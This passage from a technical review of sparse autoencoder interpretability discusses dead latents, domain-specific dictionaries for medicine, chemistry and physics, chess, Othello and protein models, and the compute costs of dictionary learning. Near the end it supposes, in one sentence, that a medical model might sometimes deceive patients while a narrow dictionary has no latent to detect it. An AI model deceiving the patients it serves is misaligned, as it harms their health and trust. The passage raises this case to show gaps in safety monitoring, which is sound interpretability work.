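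The number of activations can also be misleading. MacMillan and Ouellette had 2.39 billion, but these came from about 58,000 snapshots of the atmosphere at six-hour intervals. Neighbouring snapshots are similar, so the sample contains far fewer independent examples of rare weather than one would expect from the total. SAEs trained on a GraphCast with random weights also had latents that followed daily and seasonal cycles, because the input data has those cycles.

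SAEs for scientific models often have many dead latents, but this may be due to the models' activations rather than a lack of features in their domains. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested identical SAEs on different models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Simon et al. traced the difference to activation outliers, here meaning dimensions with a large and nearly constant value on every input.

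If w stands for a latent's encoder weights and μ for the average activation, the latent's value for an activation x has two parts before the threshold:

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu)$$

Part of a latent's pre-activation is the same for every input, and only the rest responds to content. Suppose one dimension of the activations is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a starting weight of +0.01 on the large dimension gets a constant +10 from it and fires on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. The random starting weights cause both outcomes before the SAE has learned anything about the domain.

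Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ, the length of the average activation divided by the overall size of the variation around it. At the start of training, the expected share of latents that never rise above zero is

$$P = \Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 activations. With γ = 1 almost none are dead, while with γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, 39% are. Competition makes this worse in a TopK SAE, because the latents best aligned with the average take nearly all the places. For 64 active latents out of 8,192, the corresponding formula gives 98% dead at γ = 15. On AlphaFold3, Simon and colleagues measured 98% at the start of training.

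Training revives some of these dead latents, but slowly, because the SAE has to learn the average activation first. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, between 75% and 90% were still dead after two million training steps. Subtracting the average beforehand removes the cause, and it reduced the initial share of dead latents from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to nearly zero on the protein model ESM3.

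The change also affected how many concepts the SAE found. On ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 latents and a subtracted average matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while one with 8,192 latents and no subtraction matched 73. Without subtraction, the share of dead latents also ranged from about 20% to 80% across ESM3's layers. The domain was proteins throughout, so it can't explain either difference.

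Subtracting the average still left 73% of latents dead at the start for Evo1, a model of DNA. Four of its 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so latents aligned with those four nearly always activate instead of the others. When Simon and colleagues rescaled all the components to equal variance, no latents were dead. Many features could lie in the remaining 1% of the variance, so even this extreme concentration is weak evidence that DNA needs few features.

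*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an even more extreme case. It trained an SAE on the internal vectors that AI agents exchange in place of words, and only 50 of the SAE's 4,096 latents ever fired. The paper warns against treating 50 as the size of the agents' vocabulary, because repeated token positions or a failure of training could produce the same result. The latents used in different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.906, but this does not by itself show that the tasks share a code. If each task used 47 or 48 of the 50 latents at random, the average overlap would still be about 0.89 or 0.92.

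A low number of dead latents does not reliably show how many features a domain needs, because feature splitting can keep every latent in use.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained dictionaries of many sizes on matched data from several domains. Such a study could use a single language model to compare code, mathematics and prose. Including images would require a multimodal model in which image and text tokens pass through the same layer. Images would also need a separate analysis, because an image patch and a text token are different units.

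Researchers would need to collect the same number of activations from the same layer for each domain, drawing them from many documents. They would also need to run a second version of the comparison with samples matched for vocabulary and repetition. The samples should be as similar in breadth as possible. Python alone is narrower than all web text, so one version of the code sample should cover many programming languages.

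Training dictionaries of six sizes, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, would show whether the curves cross. Using three settings for the number of active latents, such as 32, 100 and 200, and three random starts for each would take 162 runs across the three text domains, compared with 96 in the main Llama experiment. Mathematics needed 80 million unique activations for 32,000 latents, or 2,500 per latent. At that rate, the largest dictionary would need about 1.3 billion activations, which would take up about 11 terabytes per domain for a model like Llama-3.1 8B.

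The researchers would subtract each domain's average activation before training and report the squared error in the same units for every domain, alongside explained variance. The main result would be the count of recurring latents described earlier, limited to those that fire at least once per million tokens of their domain. They would train another set of dictionaries on an equal mixture of the domains to count shared latents directly.

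The experiment would need an untrained copy of the model as a control. It would also need a comparison between two random halves of the prose sample, to show how large a difference can arise by chance. The model's prediction loss on each domain would help identify any domain it has learned poorly, though losses on code and prose are not directly comparable.

Suppose the number of recurring latents for code levelled off at 100,000 while the number for prose was still rising in the largest dictionaries. If this happened at all three activity settings and in a second model, it would be good evidence that language models represent fewer reasonably common features for code than for prose. If the order of the domains changed with the activity setting or the model, there would be no general ranking to report.

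## Is a narrow domain cheaper to interpret?

Researchers might be able to interpret one domain with less work than interpreting everything, even without knowing how many features the domain contains. They could train a dictionary on a general model's activations for one kind of text, such as medicine, though this would leave most of the model undescribed. They could also study a model that has learned only one domain, such as a model trained on records of chess games.

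A dictionary trained on medical text has an advantage because rare medical features appear more often there. In the earlier calculation, an SAE needed 100 billion general tokens to learn a feature that occurs once in 100 million. If the feature occurs only in medical text, which makes up 1% of the total, 1 billion medical tokens would be enough. The medical dictionary also doesn't need latents for football or cooking, although it still needs those for grammar, numbers and everything else medicine shares with other subjects.

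### A medical dictionary for Gemma

*Resurrecting the Salmon*, by Charles O'Neill, Mudith Jayasekara and Max Kirkby of the company Parsed, makes the strongest case for this approach. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using 195,000 medical question-answer pairs (about 50 million tokens). With similar numbers of active latents, these SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than the general SAEs in Gemma Scope. Their reconstructions also did less damage to the models' predictions.

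The medical SAEs had latents for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and injuries to the femur. For comparison, the paper lists Gemma Scope latents, including ones for the word "often", forms of the verb "get", and the articles "a" and "an". Written descriptions predicted the activity of the latents in both sets of examples about equally well, with scores of at least 0.91 out of 1. The examples therefore differ in subject more than in clarity, although O'Neill and colleagues report higher scores for the medical SAEs overall.

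They then applied the test by Engels and colleagues, which treats linearly predictable error as a sign of missing features. The medical SAEs left less of this error, but their nonlinear error was a larger share of the total variance. Nonlinear error can rise even when the total error falls. Suppose a general SAE misses 30% of the variance and a linear map predicts half of that error, while a medical SAE misses 18% and a linear map predicts a tenth of it. The nonlinear error is then 15% of the variance for the general SAE and 16.2% for the medical one. If the test works as intended, the medical SAEs were missing fewer features but were no better at encoding the ones they had.

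O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. Their experiment can't establish this, partly because they describe no held-out text. They trained on 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens in their collection, and ran their interpretability tests on 49 million tokens from the same collection. Training used each token about once, which limits memorisation but doesn't show how well the SAEs would reconstruct new medical text. The interpretability tests also covered at most 1,000 latents and excluded any with fewer than 250 examples. This threshold rules out latents that fire less than about once in 200,000 tokens, so the tests don't assess the rare features that a complete dictionary would need.

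The collection is also narrower than medicine as a whole. About 94% of the examples come from one set of entrance-exam questions, and the researchers put every example into a uniform format so that the SAEs would not have to learn many features for layout. Clinical notes or conversations with patients could require features that exam questions do not.

The larger dictionaries had very little data for their size. Earlier experiments on Llama-3.1 8B suggested that SAEs need about 1,250 unique activations per latent on web text. The table compares this with the number the medical SAEs had.

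| Dictionary size | Training tokens per latent | Tokens needed at 1,250 per latent |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2,990 | 20 million |
| 65,536 | 750 | 82 million |
| 262,144 | 190 | 330 million |
| 1,048,576 | 47 | 1.3 billion |

O'Neill and colleagues also raised the target number of active latents with dictionary size, from 20 to about 650. This partly made up for the shortage of data, since a typical latent in the largest dictionary fired about 30,000 times during training, compared with 60,000 in the smallest. But more active latents also make reconstruction easier, so we can't tell how much of any improvement came from the extra width. The series therefore can't show that a medical dictionary stops improving at some size. The researchers themselves propose training on more than 2 billion medical tokens to find finer features. They also cite steering experiments as support, but the paper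 doesn't present any.

### Adding a domain to a general dictionary

SAE Boost keeps a general SAE unchanged and trains a small second SAE to predict the general SAE's errors on text from one domain. Adding the two outputs gives a more complete reconstruction. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) added 1,024 latents for each domain and trained them on a billion tokens. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole general SAE on the same text.

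The table shows the explained variance for Qwen-2.5-7B. On general text, the original SAE explained 71.9%.

| Domain | Original SAE | With 1,024 added latents | After full fine-tuning | Fine-tuned SAE on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 83.7% | 44.8% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 85.0% | 51.5% |

The added latents changed the explained variance on general text by less than 1%. Full fine-tuning worked much better within each domain but ruined the SAE for general text. These domain scores come from separate test sets, which makes the medical SAEs' gain in reconstruction more believable. The results also suggest that the medical SAEs would do badly on other subjects, but O'Neill and colleagues did not report testing this.

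Only about five of the added latents fire on each token of domain text. Allowing 50 instead of five raised the explained variance on UN debates from 77.4% to 79.8%, so most of the improvement probably came from having suitable latents rather than from more of them firing. Some of these latents look new. One responds to hydrogen in chemistry, and the closest latent in the original dictionary concerned personal relationships.

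The result shows that a few latents can make a large difference, but it doesn't establish how many features chemistry adds. Koriagin and colleagues tested only one size, 1,024 latents, and 28% of the variance in chemistry text remained unexplained.

The method also needs a lot of domain text. With fewer than 100 million training tokens, the added latents fired wrongly on other subjects and cut explained variance on general text by up to 31%. The harm became negligible after about 200 million tokens, four times the size of the medical collection. With enough training, latents for several domains can work together. Using those for chemistry, Russian and UN debates at the same time lowered explained variance in each domain by about one percentage point or less, and it stayed above 71% on general text.

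### Dictionaries for rare concepts

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to capture rare concepts by fine-tuning a general SAE for Gemma-2B on specialised text. They started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers and used a search model to find 13.9 million tokens of related web text for the fine-tuning. To measure coverage, they listed the ten output tokens that each latent promotes most strongly and checked which words from physics papers appeared on any list. The specialised SAE covered more of the rare words than an SAE fine-tuned on general web text.

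They also changed the training objective so that a few badly reconstructed tokens matter more. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while their version minimises

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

where Lᵢ is the loss on token i and N is the number of tokens in the batch. For two tokens with losses of 1 and 3, the result is close to the average of 2 when t is near zero, 2.43 when t is 1, and 2.93 when t is 10. A large t therefore makes the SAE concentrate on its worst errors, which often involve rare words. This improved coverage further and made the latents easier to describe. With the ordinary objective, the specialised latents were no easier to describe than those of the general baseline, unlike the medical latents for Gemma.

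Muhamed and colleagues tested whether SAEs could correct a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses by their gender. They switched off the latents most responsible for the classifier's reliance on gender, then measured accuracy on the group it handled worst, such as female professors.

| SAE | Latents | Accuracy on the worst group | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
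| General | 32,768 | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 32,768 | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth | 4,096 | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth | 4,096 | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Specialisation helped the full-size SAE by 12.5 percentage points, but the advantage almost disappeared once the researchers retrained the classifier. A specialised SAE with an eighth of the latents did about as well as the full-size general SAE, which supports the idea that one narrow task needs far fewer latents. However, the task involved only two professions, and the small SAE began as part of a general one that had already been trained on 2 billion tokens.

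The physics experiment also shows how an SAE can become too narrow. Repeated training on the original physics papers improved reconstruction of similar papers but made it worse on physics questions written as instructions. Muhamed and colleagues attribute this to the SAE learning the layout of the papers. Their main results do not include a test on unrelated subjects.

### Models that know only a board game

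A narrow model could be easier to interpret because researchers can list in advance much of what it ought to represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two small language models, one trained on 16 million chess games and the other on 20 million games of Othello. Both received only the moves. The chess model still chose a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear classifiers called probes could recover almost the whole board position from its activations.

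Chess has 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, counting each colour separately, which gives 768 properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". Othello has 128. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents each, and scored them in two ways. For coverage, they found the latent that best detected each property and averaged the resulting F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they took every latent that was at least 95% reliable as a sign of some property and measured how much of the position these latents recovered together. The table gives the best scores.

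| Measure | SAE on an untrained model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A coverage of 0.48 doesn't mean that the SAE found 48% of the properties. Suppose a latent fires only when there is a white knight on f3 and a white pawn on e4, and the pawn is there in a third of the positions with that knight. The knight is always there when the latent fires, but the latent doesn't fire in two-thirds of the positions with the knight, so its F1 score for the knight is 0.5. Other latents can detect the knight in the remaining positions, so reconstruction can be much better than coverage. Karvonen and colleagues found many latents that fire for combinations of pieces like this one.

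The dictionaries had at least five times as many latents as chess properties and at least 32 times as many as Othello properties, yet not every property had its own reliable latent. Coverage was better with 8,192 latents than with 4,096, although standard reconstruction metrics were about the same. These results don't show a clear limit on the number of latents needed, even for a board game.

Templeton and colleagues cite an earlier report by Robert Aizi in which SAEs found only 9 of 180 board features in an Othello model. That result and the coverage of 0.52 use different scoring rules, so comparing them doesn't tell us how much SAEs had improved.

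Among the chess strategy concepts, the best latent for "the player is in check" had a perfect F1 score, but the best latents for forks (one piece attacks several others) and pins (one piece traps another in front of the king) scored only 0.38 and 0.33. Linear probes for forks and pins reached only 0.68 and 0.67. The model may represent these two concepts nonlinearly or hardly at all, so the SAEs are not necessarily the cause of the low scores.

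Knowing the rules of a game also doesn't guarantee a correct list of features. Early work on the Othello model looked for black and white pieces, but the model represents each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Templeton and colleagues point out that dictionary learning would not have required the assumption that the model represents pieces by color. A researcher who scored an SAE against the original list could have wrongly concluded that the SAE had failed.

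### Models of proteins and children's stories

A model can have a narrow subject without being small or simple. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a public SAE for ESMC-6B, a protein model with 6 billion parameters. The SAE has 16,384 latents, 64 of them active on each amino acid in a protein. Its developers had GPT-5 write a biological description of every latent. A simple classifier that used only the most active latents assigned enzymes to 161 classes with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 57.3% for one that used short stretches of the protein sequence. The latents clearly carry information about what enzymes do, but the classifier didn't use GPT-5's descriptions, so its accuracy doesn't show whether they are correct.

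A stricter rule gives labels to far fewer latents. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model adapted to predict protein structures, with SAEs that also had 16,384 latents and 64 active. The paper compared the latents with more than 9,000 known properties of proteins and labelled a latent only if it predicted a property on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary did. Of the live latents, 13.7% passed, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. The rest may represent properties missing from the databases, or nothing meaningful. The models differ too, but much of the gap between 100% and 13.7% probably comes from requiring a tested description rather than a plausible one.

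*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) reports that its SAEs for a small protein model explained 92–96% of the variance on held-out proteins. But the layers had only 320 dimensions and the SAEs used between 252 and 727 active latents at a time. Reconstruction is easy when the number of active latents approaches or exceeds the width of the layer, so the high explained variance doesn't show that 10,240 latents are enough for proteins.

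The same problem of choosing an SAE arises for very simple prose. Muhamed and colleagues trained two SAEs, each with 64 latents, on a one-million-parameter model trained only on TinyStories. It took 21 principal components to account for most of the variation in the latents' directions when the SAE was trained with the ordinary objective, and 40 when the objective emphasised the worst errors. The stories and the model were the same, so the difference came entirely from how the researchers trained the SAEs.

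### What each step costs

Interpreting a model involves running it to collect activations, training dictionaries, describing the latents and checking the descriptions. A narrow domain affects the work required for each step differently.

By a standard rule of thumb, running a model takes 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes 6. An SAE with n latents on a layer of width d has about 2dn parameters, so training it takes about 12dn operations per token. If it needs 1,250 tokens per latent, the total for one layer is

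$$12dn \times 1{,}250n = 15{,}000\,dn^2$$

The total computation grows with the square of the dictionary size because a larger dictionary takes more computation per token and needs more tokens. A domain that needs a tenth as many latents therefore takes a hundredth of the computation. The table applies the formula to a model like Llama-3.1 8B, with 32 layers of width 4,096 and 15 trillion training tokens. It assumes each activation is used once, although researchers often reuse activations.

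| Latents per layer | Cost of dictionaries for all layers, relative to training the model |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 1 million | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 27% |
| 100 million | 27 times |
| 1 billion | 2,700 times |

The two amounts of computation are equal at about 19 million latents per layer. This is consistent with the view of Templeton and colleagues in 2024, who thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" of all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that finding them in every layer would take much more computation than training the model had. Anthropic called a full set "cost-prohibitive" with the techniques it had at the time. Neither statement is based on an estimate of the number of features, which Templeton and colleagues said they did not have. They suggested reducing the computation with SAEs that use only part of their dictionary on each token, and with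 training methods that can learn rare features from fewer examples.

When the dictionary is small, running the model takes more computation than training the dictionary. Training 16,384 latents on one layer of the same model takes about a twentieth as much computation as running the whole model on the same tokens, so cutting the dictionary to 8,192 latents would save very little unless it also reduced the number of tokens. A general model also takes as much computation to run on a token of medical text as on any other token.

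Training a separate dictionary for each of many domains can take more compute than training one general dictionary. Suppose a general dictionary needs a million latents, of which 500,000 are useful everywhere and ten domains need 50,000 more each. A dictionary for one domain has 550,000 latents and takes about 30% as much compute to train as the general one, so ten take three times as much. SAE Boost's approach, which here means training the shared latents once and adding 50,000 for each domain, would take less. With 200 million tokens per domain, it would take about 60% as much compute as the general dictionary, not counting the compute for running the model. Nobody has measured how many latents real domains share, so the saving could be larger or smaller.

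The computation needed to describe latents rises in proportion to their number. O'Neill and colleagues allowed up to 4,208 tokens of context for each description, so a million latents could require about 4 billion tokens of input to a language model. They limited their tests to 1,000 latents to save computation. Testing the descriptions takes further computation because it requires new examples of text on which each latent does and doesn't fire.

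The clearest advantage of some narrow domains is that features are easier to check. A chess program can calculate whether there is a knight on f3 or a king is in check for any number of positions, so no person or language model has to judge. Karvonen and colleagues could train an SAE in less than a day on one graphics processor and evaluate it in under five minutes. Biology has databases that serve a similar purpose. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) compared the latents of a DNA model with known binding sites on human chromosome 14. Code could have the same advantage, because a compiler can identify variables, types and syntax errors exactly. Medicine and fiction have no comparable source of correct answers.

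Training for the game models took little computation because the models were small, not because their subject was narrow. They had eight layers of width 512, or about 25 million parameters, and an SAE for a general language model of that size would take a similar amount of computation. The protein model with 6 billion parameters has a narrow subject but needs about as much computation per token as a general model of the same size. The simplest algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a few symbols, involve both small models and few features.

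Templeton and colleagues suspect that models spread many features over several layers, so that dictionaries for single layers find only parts of them. Even with a complete dictionary for every layer, researchers would still have to work out how features combine to produce the model's behaviour. This should be easier with fewer features, since 10,000 features have about 50 million possible pairs while a million have 500 billion, but nobody has compared the effort across domains.

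### Inputs from outside the domain

If a hospital uses a general model, patients may also ask it for legal advice, switch languages or paste in a computer program. The model has features for all of these, but an SAE trained on medical text may have no latents for them. The SAE will then omit those features or describe them with medical latents that happen to point in a similar direction.

In the SAE Boost experiments, full fine-tuning on chemistry reduced the variance the SAE explained on general text from 71.9% to 44.8%, even though the number of active latents per token rose from 50 to 95. General dictionaries also have gaps. The original SAE, trained mostly on English educational pages, explained 34.8% of the variance on Japanese text, and adding 1,024 latents raised this to 69.5%.

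Some latents carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on text, but their Golden Gate Bridge latent also fired on photographs of the bridge. They don't report how well the dictionaries reconstructed image activations in general, though. Their training text was very broad, so a dictionary trained on medical text might not transfer as well.

The gaps matter most for safety. O'Neill and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues, who found features for refusing a request in SAEs trained on conversations but not in SAEs trained on ordinary web text. A dictionary trained only on exam questions could similarly lack a latent for deception, even if the model sometimes deceives patients.

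A researcher could treat a sudden fall in explained variance as a sign that an input lies outside the dictionary's domain. This check would probably catch a change from English to Japanese, but it could easily miss a single unfamiliar feature in an otherwise ordinary medical conversation. If that feature accounted for 1% of the variance, the explained variance would fall by no more than about one percentage point, which is well within the normal variation between texts.
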